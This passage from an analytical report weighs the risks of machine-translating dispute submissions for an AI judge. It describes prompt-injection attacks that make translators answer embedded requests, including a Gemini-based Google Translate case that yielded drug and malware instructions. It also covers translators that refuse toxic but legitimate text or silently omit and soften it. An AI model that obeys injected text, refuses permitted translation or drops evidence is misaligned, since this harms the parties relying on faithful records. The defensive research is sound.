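With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of harmless texts, this detector caught 78 to 88% of attacks in Russian, Chinese and Arabic on a benchmark made up largely of standard attack templates, but only 4 to 6% on the most varied benchmark. It caught just 3% of the attacks on the varied benchmark in English, so it missed them because they were unfamiliar, and translating them first wouldn't have helped. An instruction that a party wrote for one particular dispute would probably be unfamiliar too.

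Both of these systems look for jailbreaks. *MIPIAD* is closer to the problem in a dispute because its developers trained it on instructions inserted into documents. Its best version had an F1 score of 0.92 across English and Bangla, but a detector that flagged everything scored 0.83 because more than 70% of the test texts contained attacks. The published figures imply that the best version missed about 11% of attacks and flagged about 11% of harmless documents. The language-model filter that Vo and colleagues tested also targets injected instructions, and it too needed no translation.

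Detectors that perform poorly in other languages can be hard to spot, because they may raise no alarm. According to *SingGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 caught only 29% of the toxic prompts in one multilingual collection, although 95% of its alarms were correct. An operator who checked only the alarms would think it was working well. SingGuard-4B, a newer detector that also works on the original text, averaged an F1 score of 0.87 on multilingual prompts.

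Language can also affect a detector when the attack stays in English. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 19 guards, which are models that approve or block each action of an AI agent. The study translated only the user's request into five languages and left everything else unchanged, including any injected text. One guard with 9 billion parameters missed 3.7 percentage points more of the attacks when the request was in Swahili, and 7.4 points more when it was in Amharic. A mid-sized guard blocked 5 points more of the harmless actions when the request was in Amharic. Guards made specifically for agents changed their verdicts most often.

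Frontier models' results changed by about a point at most. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts when the researchers withheld the request, so it was stable because it didn't rely on the request. Stability therefore doesn't prove that frontier models read every language well. The experiment does suggest that some detectors depend on English much more than others, and an operator with a strong model as its detector may gain little from translating.

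### The break-even calculation

The chance that an injected instruction succeeds after translation is the product of three probabilities:

P(success after translation) = P(survives) × P(undetected) × P(obeyed in English)

The second probability applies to instructions that have survived, and the third to those that have also escaped detection. Write *s* for the survival rate, *d* for the share of surviving instructions that the detector catches, and *o*ₑ for the rate at which the model obeys instructions in English. The chance of success is then *s*(1 − *d*)*o*ₑ. If the model reads the original with no detector, the chance is just *o*ₗ, the rate at which it obeys instructions in that language. Translation lowers the risk when

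*d* > 1 − *o*ₗ / (*s* × *o*ₑ)

In the reviewing experiment by Theocharopoulos and colleagues, 19.8% of recommendations became harsher with the Arabic instruction and 99.2% with the English one. If 80% of instructions survive translation and there is no detector, the success rate after translation is 0.8 × 0.992, or about 79%, roughly four times the rate under direct reading. To bring it below 19.8%, a detector would have to catch more than 1 − 0.198/0.794, or about 75%, of the instructions that survive.

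The 19.8% includes ordinary noise, since adding the Arabic text also made 17.2% of recommendations more lenient. If noise pushes recommendations in either direction about equally often, obedience accounts for only the difference, 2.6%, and the break-even point rises to 97%. A detector can reach that level, but it may raise many false alarms. *MIPIAD*'s neural detector caught 98% of attacks when used alone but, judging by its precision, also flagged about 53% of harmless documents.

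The result is very different for a language in which the model already follows the instruction. The Chinese instruction made 88.0% of recommendations harsher and the Japanese one 99.0%. Both are above 79%, so translation would lower the risk even without a detector, because some instructions don't survive it. The table shows the share of surviving instructions that the detector must catch at different survival rates.

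| Language of the instruction | Success under direct reading | If 50% survive | If 80% survive | If all survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 19.8% | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| Arabic, noise removed | 2.6% | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| Chinese | 88.0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Japanese | 99.0% | 0% | 0% | under 1% |

The survival rates are guesses, and the obedience rates come from one small Llama 3 model. The obedience rates also may not apply to clumsy translations, which a model might obey less readily than English that somebody wrote. Other models give less extreme results. Across the seven open models in *MIPIAD*'s tests, injected instructions succeeded 31.1% of the time in English and 26.0% in Bangla, and three of the seven obeyed more often in Bangla. If 80% of the Bangla instructions survived translation into English, the average success rate would fall from 26.0% to 24.9%, so translation would help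 slightly even without a detector.

So far the comparison has given direct reading no detector of its own, which is generous to translation. If a detector catches a share *d*ₗ of the instructions in the original language, the condition becomes

*d* > 1 − (1 − *d*ₗ) × *o*ₗ / (*s* × *o*ₑ)

Suppose a detector catches half of the hostile instructions in the original language. With 80% of instructions surviving translation and the original 19.8% figure, the English detector must then catch 88% of the surviving Arabic instructions, rather than 75%, for translation not to add risk. For Chinese, it must catch 45% rather than none. If detection works equally well on originals and translations, the comparison depends only on how many instructions survive translation and how often the model obeys them. Translation would then quadruple the risk for Arabic and reduce it by about a tenth for Chinese.

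The low Arabic rate gives no protection against an English instruction inside an Arabic submission, and translation would leave that instruction largely unchanged. The operator would need a detector that can find the instruction whether or not the submission is translated, and could run it on the untranslated submission.

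## How the translator itself can be steered or fail

The break-even calculation assumes that the translator either passes an injected instruction through or loses it. A translator built on a language model can also obey the instruction. The judging model then receives text that isn't a translation but is presented as the party's own statement.

Older translation systems had little capacity to follow instructions contained in a submission. One example is NLLB-200, an open system from Meta that covers Swahili. Developers trained these systems only on pairs of matching sentences in two languages. That training doesn't teach them to answer questions or carry out commands, so they should translate an instruction like any other sentence.

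A general language model is trained to follow instructions in its prompt. When an operator uses one as a translator, the prompt combines an instruction to translate with the party's text. The model receives both as a single sequence of tokens and has to distinguish the instruction from the text to be translated. If the party's text contains an instruction of its own, the translator must understand it well enough to put it into English without acting on it. The judging model also has difficulty separating instructions from submissions, but it can leave an injected instruction out of its decision, whereas a complete translation has to include it.

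Translation-tuned models fall in between. They are general models trained further on translations, such as the one Google describes in its *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026). The extra training makes them translate by default, but they may still be able to follow other instructions.

Researchers who translate datasets with general-purpose models often include a warning in the prompt not to act on the source text. The prompt in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tells the model to treat the source as plain text and follow no instructions in it. The prompt in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) tells the model not to answer the text.

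Such warnings only partly protect the translator. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, tested prompts of increasing strength on six open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their robustness score is one minus the average predicted chance that an attack succeeds, and it closely matched measured success rates. For translation, the score rose from 0.265 with the weakest prompt to 0.487 with the strongest, so about half the attacks would still work. Translation scored lowest of the four tasks, while reading comprehension, which is closer to a judging model's work, reached 0.831. In a pipeline that uses similar models for both jobs, the translator may therefore be easier to hijack than the judge.

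### From the 2024 test suite to current models

The first broad comparison of translator types came from the 2024 competition at WMT, an annual machine translation conference. For *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (2024), Miceli-Barone and Sun gave the systems general-knowledge questions to translate, then added an instruction to answer the question instead. GPT-4o mini classed each output as a translation, an answer or something else.

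| Type of translator | Translations, no attack | Translations, direct instruction | Answers, direct instruction | Output ended in a question mark, direct instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 92% | 48% | 46% | 62% |
| Translation-tuned language models | 93% | 65% | 26% | 95% |
| Commercial online services | 91% | 76% | 14% | 94% |
| Other competition entries | 62% | 40% | 22% | 72% |

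The general models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3, were the easiest to divert. The last column suggests that the grader overcounted answers from the other types. Translated questions normally end in a question mark and answers normally don't, yet 95% of the translation-tuned models' outputs ended in one, while the grader classed 26% as answers. At least 21% of the outputs must therefore have ended in a question mark and been classed as answers, and many of those were probably translations that the grader misclassified. Judged by question marks instead, the direct instruction diverted only about 6% of the commercial services' outputs.

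The commercial services lost their lead under two of the four more elaborate attacks, where they produced translations about half the time, the same as the translation-tuned models. The results for "other" entries can't show whether older designs are safer, because that group mixes older architectures with unknown ones, and some of its members translated badly even without an attack. However, Miceli-Barone and Sun cite their own earlier study, which found purpose-trained systems more robust than prompted language models.

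None of the language pairs had English as the target, the direction the seller in Mombasa needs. Two pairs started from Czech or Japanese rather than English. For those pairs, the share of inputs that general models translated was 38 percentage points lower when the direct instruction was in the source language than when it was in English. This is limited evidence, but it gives no reason to expect an attack in the party's own language to fail.

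The commercial services in that test may have changed since then. Google moved Google Translate to its Gemini models in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*. Two months later, users found that it sometimes answered requests in the text instead of translating them, and one user obtained instructions for making drugs and malware. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported that this happened only in the new Advanced mode and only for some languages. Switching to Classic mode avoided it.

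*Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026) covers one day's tests from one location. It doesn't cover document translation or the programming interface, which a dispute service would probably use. Google had not commented by 9 February, and there seems to be no public report of a fix. Google's bug bounty programme excludes prompt injection (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*), so outside researchers have less reason to report such cases. Writing about other Google products, Gavish (2026) says in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the problem can't be solved once and then left alone. A supplier can also replace the model behind a translation service, which makes an operator's earlier security tests obsolete.

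Attack-success rates don't distinguish between a translator that translates an inserted instruction and one that leaves it out. A newer test separates these outcomes. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) inserted questions into 278 English texts, some with wording typical of attacks, and had models translate the texts into five European languages. The table shows how often each model answered, omitted or translated the question. Reasoning settings control how much the model works through a problem before it replies.

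| Model | Answered | Omitted | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 16.9% | 19.1% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 3.6% | 4.3% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 47.8% | 7.2% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | 8.3% | 6.1% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.1% | 43.5% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high reasoning | 14.0% | 39.6% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.5% | 4.3% | 56.8% |
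| Llama 3.3 70B with the SecAlign defence | 2.2% | 46.4% | 53.6% |

Rows can add up to more than 100% because a model may both translate a question and answer it. On average, 12.7% of outputs did both, which leaves the translated statement with text the party never wrote.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash translated suspicious text much better when they reasoned more, but Claude Opus 4.6 still omitted about 40% of it. SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions in its input, almost entirely stopped Llama from obeying them but raised its omission rate from 4.3% to 46.4%.

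When a translator drops an injected instruction, it removes evidence that a party tried to manipulate the proceedings. It may also drop legitimate text, because honest submissions are full of instructions and questions. The seller's messages to the carrier might include "Don't unload until the buyer has counted the crates", which is evidence about who was careless. Even without attack wording, models omitted 10.7% of the inserted questions, averaged over translation and three other tasks. Those questions were unrelated to the surrounding text, so models should be less likely to omit relevant ones.

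Hermon and colleagues reduced these omissions by retraining an 8-billion-parameter SecAlign model to process suspicious text rather than ignore it. On unseen examples from translation and two other tasks, omissions fell from 17.7% to 9.2%, and the model still answered none of the inserted questions.

### Failures without an attacker

A translator with safety training may, like the judging model, wrongly refuse to process an account of threats or abuse. Bell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate some toxic comments into English. It refused by far the most often for Thai and the least often for a group of languages that included Amharic, Arabic and Tamil. The datasets differed, so the content may explain the pattern as much as the language does.

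Further training on translation data reduced refusals in every language. Human annotators checked a sample of the previously refused texts in five languages and found that the retrained model had translated all of them. However, toxicity detection on the new translations improved mainly in languages with plenty of web text and got worse in some languages with little. An operator could therefore eliminate refusals in Swahili but end up with worse Swahili translations, so it needs to test for both refusals and translation quality.

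Asking the translator to be faithful can make refusals more common. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 3% of the texts in collections of online posts without guidelines, and up to 8% with guidelines that included keeping profanity. Tower-7B, a translation-tuned model, gained little from the same guidelines and tended to keep its own style. A model that is less responsive to its prompt may be harder to hijack, but it will also be harder for the operator to make it keep a threat word for word.

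Larger models may refuse far less often. In *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash left only 4 of 21,599 lines empty because of safety filters, though retrying didn't recover them. Those four were political sentences, and the rate may not hold for a file about an assault.

Softening is a different failure. A translator might turn *nitakuua* ("I will kill you") into "I will hurt you", which still looks like a threat and sets off no refusal alarm. The refusal figures don't include such cases, so a low refusal rate is no evidence that threats come through at full strength. (Even an accurate translation can lose tone, but here the translator has changed what the person threatened to do.)

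A model asked to translate sometimes doesn't produce a translation at all. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026), Gemma 2 models failed to produce a recognisable translation in 15.8 to 36.0% of cases and Gemma 3 models in 5.3 to 10.6%, depending on the test setting. These failures include outputs that were empty, in the wrong language, or in a language that an automatic classifier couldn't identify with confidence. The models are small, but an operator might run models like these on its own machines to keep files confidential.

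Mixed-language text causes subtler errors. *IndicIFEval* (2026) describes incomplete translations, different words translated as the same word, and foreign phrases translated along with the surrounding text. If the seller's Swahili message quotes the buyer's English reply, the translator may paraphrase the quotation, and the judging model then can't determine which English words the buyer wrote.

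A wrong language label can have a similar effect. Miceli-Barone and Sun sent English attacks to commercial services set up to translate from Czech or Japanese. For four of the five attack formats, the output was in the correct language 30 to 65 percentage points less often than when the attacks were in the expected language. The fifth format, a direct instruction, showed no such drop, so the mismatch can't be the only cause.

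Translators also invent text. Text recognition may extract only scraps of words from a smudged delivery note, and a language model can turn them into a complete sentence about the delivery. The English sentence then appears to be evidence, although the note doesn't contain it.

### Why fluent errors are harder to notice

Suppose the seller writes *mnunuzi alisaini bila kulalamika*, "the buyer signed without complaining". One translator returns "buyer signed bila kulalamika", and another returns "the buyer signed and complained". Anyone reading the first can see that something is missing and ask about it, but the second reverses the seller's defence in a sentence that reads normally.

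A language model chooses words that are likely to follow one another in English, so its sentences can be smooth even where it has mistranslated the Swahili. Readers who don't know Swahili tend to judge a translation by how natural it sounds, which is no longer a good guide to accuracy. Older systems also made many fluent mistakes, but their worst failures were often obvious.

Overall quality scores can also hide the problem. The standard ones count the words or characters a translation shares with a reference version, and Miceli-Barone and Sun warn that they may not reveal successful attacks. Leaving one sentence out of a ten-page statement hardly changes the score, even if the case depends on that sentence.

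### Limiting the damage and catching errors

The operator can first limit what a hijacked translator can do. The translator needs no tools, no internet access and no access to the other party's file. With a fresh session for each submission, text from the seller can't make the translator reveal the buyer's confidential settlement figure or change the translation of the buyer's documents. Isolation doesn't detect attacks or errors, however, and a translator with access to only one document can still mistranslate it or pass an injected instruction on to the judging model.

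Isolation also affects how cautious the translator should be. Hermon and colleagues consider a system that must either keep a suspicious passage or drop it. If *α* is the probability that the passage is hostile, dropping it is the better choice when

*α* > *C*_f / (*C*_f + *C*_s)

where *C*_f is the cost of losing an honest passage and *C*_s is the cost of a successful hijack. If a hijack is nine times as costly as a lost passage, the system should drop anything with more than a 10% chance of being hostile. If isolation and later checks make the two costs equal, the threshold rises to 50%, and fewer honest sentences disappear. In a dispute, a better option is to translate the passage and flag it, which this two-way choice leaves out.

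A translator that sees only one party's file lacks context. The buyer's invoice might show what a Swahili trade term in the other party's submission refers to, but that party's translator can't consult it. A glossary that both parties have approved would supply some of that information without giving either side's file to the other's translator.

Sentence-by-sentence alignment catches omissions. Ordinary software, separate from the translator, numbers the sentences in the original and requires an English counterpart for each. An empty line, a skipped question or an added paragraph then shows up as a mismatch. The translator should still see the surrounding sentences, because Swahili *alisaini* can mean "he signed" or "she signed" and an earlier sentence may show which is meant. Alignment needs a source text, so if a model translates directly from a scanned image, as TranslateGemma can, the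 operator must also transcribe the scan.

Counting sentences won't reveal that a translated sentence means the opposite of the original, and it raises false alarms when a translator legitimately merges two short sentences. Comparing meanings is less reliable than counting. Hermon and colleagues checked an automatic comparison against human labels on 99 translations, and the two agreed on 89.9%. The comparison identified 16 of the 21 translations in which a person had found an omission. GPT-5.4, used as a grader, agreed with the human labels on only 77.8%. The better method relied on reference translations written with and without the inserted question, which an operator wouldn't have.

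A second translator of another type can catch some errors of meaning. If the main translator is a language model, the second could be an older design such as NLLB-200, which is less likely to follow the same instruction or refuse the same passage. A program compares the two English versions and sends serious differences to a human translator. If one version of the seller's sentence had "without complaining" and the other had "and complained", that difference would be enough to stop the case for a check.

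Agreement between the two systems is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both may have learned the same mistake from similar training text, and both may translate an injected instruction perfectly. The comparison will also be noisiest where the parties most need it. Bell and colleagues found that the benefit of translating with NLLB depended more on the amount of web text in the language than the benefit of translating with language models did. Frequent false disagreements in Swahili would cause the seller delay and expense.

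An operator who runs an open model can add another check by probing the translator's internal activity, which commercial services don't let customers access. Qin and colleagues trained a probe to predict, before the model writes anything, whether the model will obey an injected instruction. On translation, the probe caught 92.3% of the attacks that would have succeeded, but it also blocked 30.7% of those that the model would have resisted. It can't detect ordinary mistranslations.

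Without a rule for passages the translator refuses, a sentence such as "I can't help with that" may enter the English file, where the judging model could mistake it for the seller's reply to an accusation. The service should mark the passage as untranslated, try the second translator and then send it to a human translator. It should also hold the case and pause the party's deadline until the translated passage is in the file.

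Automatic refusal detectors are an unreliable trigger for that rule. People checked the texts flagged by the detector that Bell and colleagues used, and found that all the Thai and German ones were real refusals but only 40% of the Arabic ones were. A translation that softens a threat is worse than a false flag, because the detector finds no refusal and the rule never applies. Someone who reads Swahili has to compare the translated passage with the original to catch the change, and the operator could reserve that check for passages about violence or abuse.

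## How the judging model reads originals and translations

Language can affect the outcome even if the seller's statement contains no injected instruction and the translation is reasonably accurate. The judging model may interpret Swahili less accurately than English, or may favour English text even when it interprets both correctly. The seller in Mombasa could lose because the model misread the point about the signature, or because it read that point correctly but still favoured the buyer's English.

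### Understanding the original or the translation

Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond English*, compared direct reading with translation on four tasks, covering 35 languages in all. They treated a prompt as having up to four parts: the instruction, the text to work on, some worked examples and the answer. They used Google Translate to put all, some or none of these parts into English, which gave 24 set-ups for most tasks. Translating only some parts, which they call selective pre-translation, resembles the mixed designs an AI mediator could use.

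Most of the results come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 250 examples per language. For each language, Mondshine and colleagues report how far the best set-up beat direct reading and how far it beat full translation, so a reader can tell which of the two did better.

| Task | Languages where direct reading did better | Languages where full translation did better |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer to a question in a text | 10 | 1 |
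| Listing the people, places and organisations in a text | 8 | 3 |
| Deciding whether one sentence supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another | 2 | 9 |
| Summarising a news article | 0 | 10 |

The scoring favours direct reading when the task is to find answers or list names, because it compares the model's wording with the original text. When the model answered in English, the researchers translated the answer back into the original language, so a correct answer could lose marks for different wording. An AI mediator rarely needs to reproduce a party's exact words, except when it quotes a contract or copies a name from a delivery note.

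Comparing two sentences is closer to weighing evidence. The model only has to choose one of three labels, so the wording of its answer can't affect the score. The next table gives the accuracy that the published figures imply for seven of the eleven languages.

| Language | Direct reading | Full translation | Best set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 46% | 57% | 73% |
| Hindi | 40% | 59% | 64% |
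| Thai | 38% | 52% | 57% |
| Bulgarian | 46% | 67% | 72% |
| German | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| Chinese | 54% | 61% | 63% |
| Turkish | 57% | 53% | 57% |

Random guessing would score about 33%. On this kind of judgment, translation helped most in the languages for which the model had the least training text. In the five languages that the researchers class as low-resource for this task, full translation beat direct reading by 8 to 21 percentage points. In the other six, the difference ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 6.

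The last column exaggerates the benefit of selective translation. For each language, it shows the best of 12 set-ups, which the researchers picked after they had the scores. With 250 examples, a score can easily move by 3 points through chance. This selection and chance variation probably help explain why the best Swahili score is higher than the best English score of 69%. Across the four tasks, the best set-up beat direct reading in 90% of languages and full translation in 92%, but those figures have the same problem.

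Across all the set-ups, Mondshine and colleagues found that the language of the text itself made almost no difference to sentence comparison. Some of the advantage of full translation may therefore have come from English instructions and examples, which an operator can use without translating the submission. For finding answers and listing names, scores were clearly higher when the text stayed in its original language, especially for low-resource languages. A judging model may be better at finding the date on a Swahili delivery note when it reads the original, even if it weighs the seller's argument better in English.

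Poor translation also did less harm when some of the prompt stayed in the original language. In the question-answering test, the correlation between translation quality and the model's score was 0.23 with full translation and 0.05 with the best set-up that translated only part of the prompt. Even 0.23 is weak, so the difference is only weak evidence.

A model's accuracy in a language can also depend on the language of the worked examples in its prompt. Tu, Xue and Shi (2025), in *Blessing of Multilinguality*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo six solved maths problems before each new problem in Swahili. It got 63.6% right after English examples, 68.0% after examples in a mix of languages with plenty of training text, and 73.6% after Swahili ones. An operator who shows the judging model sample disputes only in English may therefore underestimate how well it can judge submissions in their original languages.

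Comparing two texts is closer still to judging a dispute. In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models whether a claim that fact-checkers had already examined was relevant to a social media post. Human annotators had labelled 16,000 such pairs in 20 languages. Translating both texts into English improved results in most conditions, notably for low-resource languages.

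Vykopal and colleagues found that scores fell by about 4.5% on average when the post and the claim were in different languages, and fell most for the smaller models. A judging model that reads submissions directly must also compare texts in different languages, such as English from the buyer and Swahili from the seller. But some languages remained harder than others after translation, so part of the gap between languages came from what the posts were about, and a low score in a language doesn't prove that the model reads it badly.

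On mixed-language pairs, the smaller models did about 5% better when the prompt asked them to reason step by step than when it asked them to translate both texts before answering. If an operator has the model read the originals directly, asking it to reason step by step may be more useful than asking it to translate them first.

GPT-3.5 is long outdated, and newer models read low-resource languages better, though models from 2024 and 2025 still did worse in them than in English. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that studied refusals) reports how often several models picked the better of two answers in a multilingual test that draws on native speakers' material. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time in English and 60.5%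 in Swahili. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82.8% and 68.5%, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 86.5% and 74.2%. The test material differs between languages, so the gaps don't measure reading ability alone.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by using professional translations of the same questions in every language. Llama 3.3 70B and one of the Qwen3 models still did little better than chance when choosing between two answers in Swahili or Yoruba. Even a mediocre translation would probably help models that weak. The case for translating is weaker for a model like Gemini 2.5 Flash, and neither experiment compared its scores with and without machine translation.

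### Preferring English

Better comprehension wouldn't remove a preference for English text. To test for this preference, Zhou and colleagues gave seven models questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer written in different languages, and asked which answer was better. The models were GPT-5.1, Llama 3.3 70B, two Qwen3 models, the multilingual model Aya Expanse, and two models built for judging, Prometheus 2 and M-Prometheus. The test covered English and 14 other languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, with 11,478 questions in each.

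Their measure of English preference is

English preference = *a* − *b*

where *a* is the judge's accuracy when the correct answer is in English, and *b* is its accuracy when the correct answer is in the other language.

Suppose a judge sees 100 questions twice. With the correct answers in English and the wrong ones in Swahili, it chooses correctly 90 times. With the languages swapped, it chooses correctly 70 times. Its English preference is 90% − 70%, or 20 percentage points. It picked the English answer 90 times in one run and 30 times in the other, which makes 120 times out of 200, although English was correct only 100 times. In general, the share of English choices is

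½ + (*a* − *b*)/2

so a preference of 20 points means that the judge chooses English 60% of the time instead of 50%.

This design largely separates preference from comprehension. A judge that read only English could still do well by checking the English answer and choosing the other whenever the English one was wrong. It would score the same in both runs, so its preference would be zero. Choosing by elimination works less well in a dispute, where the buyer and the seller may both be partly right.

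When the question was in English, most judges preferred English answers to those in most other languages, even though the prompt told them not to consider language. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse still almost always preferred English, M-Prometheus almost always preferred the other language, and Prometheus 2's preference depended on the language. An operator who writes the judging instructions in English is therefore using the condition in which judges most consistently preferred English. Switching the instructions to Swahili might only reverse the preference and put the buyer at a disadvantage.

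The language of the answers generally mattered more than that of the question. This counts against having the model read submissions in their original languages, because the operator controls the wording of the question but the parties write the submissions.

The result for GPT-5.1 is less reliable than the others. For budget reasons, the researchers showed it each pair in only one order, so any tendency to favour the first or second answer could have affected its score. Most of the judges also had to reply with a single digit and no explanation, whereas an AI mediator would normally write out its reasons.

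When both answers were in the same language, judging models lost more accuracy outside English in the humanities and social sciences than in science and engineering. Business and economics had some of the largest losses and mathematics had some of the smallest. A dispute about broken tiles involves arithmetic, but most of the argument is about commercial conduct, where the loss is likely to be larger.

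### Unfamiliar wording explains only part of it

Judges might prefer English simply because it is familiar. Earlier research had found that models tend to favour text with low perplexity, which is a measure of how surprising the text is to the model. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ )

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after reading everything before it. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Swahili usually surprises a model more than English does, so a taste for predictable text would look like a taste for English.

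Zhou and colleagues compared M-Prometheus's preferences with the difference in perplexity between English and Chinese answers. The correlation was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation. At the same perplexity difference, M-Prometheus was also more likely to choose an English answer when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English.

They then fitted two models to the judges' preferences, one using perplexity alone and one that also included the language:

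*y* = β₀ + β₁Δ + γₗ

Here *y* is the strength of the preference for the first answer, Δ is the difference in log perplexity, and γₗ is an adjustment for the language *l*. The perplexity-only version omits γₗ. Adding γₗ explained more of the variation. The improvement was largest for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much smaller for Chinese.

The perplexity figures contain some noise because GPT-4.1 rewrote the answers in each judge's own style to make them sound natural, and nobody checked all the rewrites by hand. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this could make perplexity look less important than it is. Still, if both wording and language affect the judgments, translation should remove the effect of language but may leave the effect of wording.

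### Different verdicts on the same content

An operator also needs to know whether the judging model reaches the same verdict on the same statement in another language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this with five models on five tasks, covering 25 languages. They gave the models matching versions of each question and its correct answer across languages, and asked them to mark the answer as correct or incorrect, or grade it from 1 to 5.

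Their measure of agreement, Fleiss' kappa, corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P* is how often two language versions of the same item receive the same verdict, and *P*ₑ is how often they would by chance. The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The average score was about 0.3, which Fu and Liu take to mean that models are not yet reliable judges across languages.

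Kappa can make the inconsistency look worse than it was, however. Every answer in the test was correct, so a good judge would say "correct" almost every time, and chance agreement would be very high. The published accuracy and kappa together imply the actual rate of agreement:

| Judge and task | Verdicts of "correct" | Kappa | Implied agreement between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, questions about a text | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
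| GPT-4o, questions about a text | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| GPT-4o, maths problems | 85.0% | 0.24 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths problems | 64.3% | 0.10 | 59% |

GPT-4o had its best kappa on summaries, but it still gave two language versions different verdicts about a fifth of the time. GPT-3.5's kappa on questions about a text was only 0.14, even though its verdicts agreed 96% of the time. The figures for maths and summaries are worrying even without the correction for chance, because a party has good reason to object if its statement would receive a different verdict in another language.

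Agreement with the English verdict tended to be higher for European languages than for languages such as Arabic and Telugu. Neither a larger model nor extra multilingual training reliably improved consistency. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised consistency (kappa) from 0.25 to 0.32 on questions about a text when the marking guidelines were general. Grades from 1 to 5 were usually less consistent than yes-or-no verdicts, so a mediator that scores each side's case may be more sensitive to language than one that decides a series of narrow questions.

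Translating every submission into English would hide this inconsistency, because the model would give only one verdict on each statement. That verdict could still be wrong, and the operator would have no second verdict to compare it with.

In a later paper, *When Languages Disagree* (June 2026), Fu and Lu describe a way to use such disagreements. The judge translates each item into several languages and assesses every version separately. The program then calculates the share of version pairs with the same verdict. If that share is below 0.8, the judge receives all the verdicts and reasons and tries again, for up to three rounds. With four versions there are six pairs, and a single dissenting verdict reduces the share to three out of six, so all four verdicts must match to meet the threshold.

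The method improved GPT-4.1's accuracy on a test of cause and effect from 82.8% to 85.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 85.5% to 88.6%. Consistency also improved, with kappa rising from about 0.18 to about 0.27 for both. On the small Qwen model used for most of the experiments, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 63.4%. Having that model reconsider in one language raised accuracy to 60.7%, so somewhat less than half of the gain came from reconsidering and the rest from the other languages.

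A majority vote across languages was much less dependable, reducing the Qwen model's accuracy on the same test to 49.0%, about the level of guessing, because the model could make the same mistake in several languages. With more than three rounds, that model's agreement kept rising while its accuracy fell. An operator who uses dual reading would therefore do better to re-examine a case when the verdicts disagree than to settle it by majority vote.

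### Translated prose beside original prose

Once the seller's statement is in English, the judging model can no longer prefer English to Swahili, but it is now comparing the buyer's own prose with a machine translation of the seller's. Translated text often has plainer wording than native writing and follows the source language more closely. Linguists call this style translationese, and the judging model could favour or penalise it.

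Zhang and colleagues studied this in 30 languages, ten each with high, medium and low resources. For every item, the judge chose between a human text and a machine version that had gone through another language and back, using the NLLB-200 translator. The two texts had to be within 5% of each other in length. The judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted only the pairs where its choice stayed the same. Their measure of bias is

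*S* = *M* / (*M* + *H*)

where *M* is the number of pairs in which the judge chose the machine text both times, and *H* is the number in which it chose the human text both times. If a judge is consistent on 160 of 200 pairs and chooses the machine text in 24 of those, *S* is 24/160, or 0.15.

GPT-4o scored low in high-resource languages and much higher in low-resource ones. Zhang and colleagues describe this as judges systematically favouring machine-translated text, but a judge with no preference between two equally good texts would score 0.5, and a score of 0.15 means that it chose the human text 85% of the time.

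The detailed results come from a version of the test in which the machine text also contained a planted error, so a perfect judge would score 0. On open-ended questions, the unmodified judge averaged 0.09 in high-resource languages, 0.11 in medium-resource ones and 0.27 in low-resource ones. It scored 0.34 in Zulu and 0.47 in Yoruba, where it was choosing almost at random between a sound human text and a faulty machine text.

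That failure is serious, but a bias toward translationese may not have caused it. A judging model that processes Yoruba poorly might miss the planted error. Some of the human texts were also careful human translations, so comparing them with machine translations doesn't fully separate original writing from translated writing.

The researchers found two features that correlated with choosing the machine text. Its internal representation was closer to that of English than the human text's was, and it was easier to predict from an English translation of the content. These correlations don't establish a cause, but they are consistent with the earlier evidence that models favour familiar wording.

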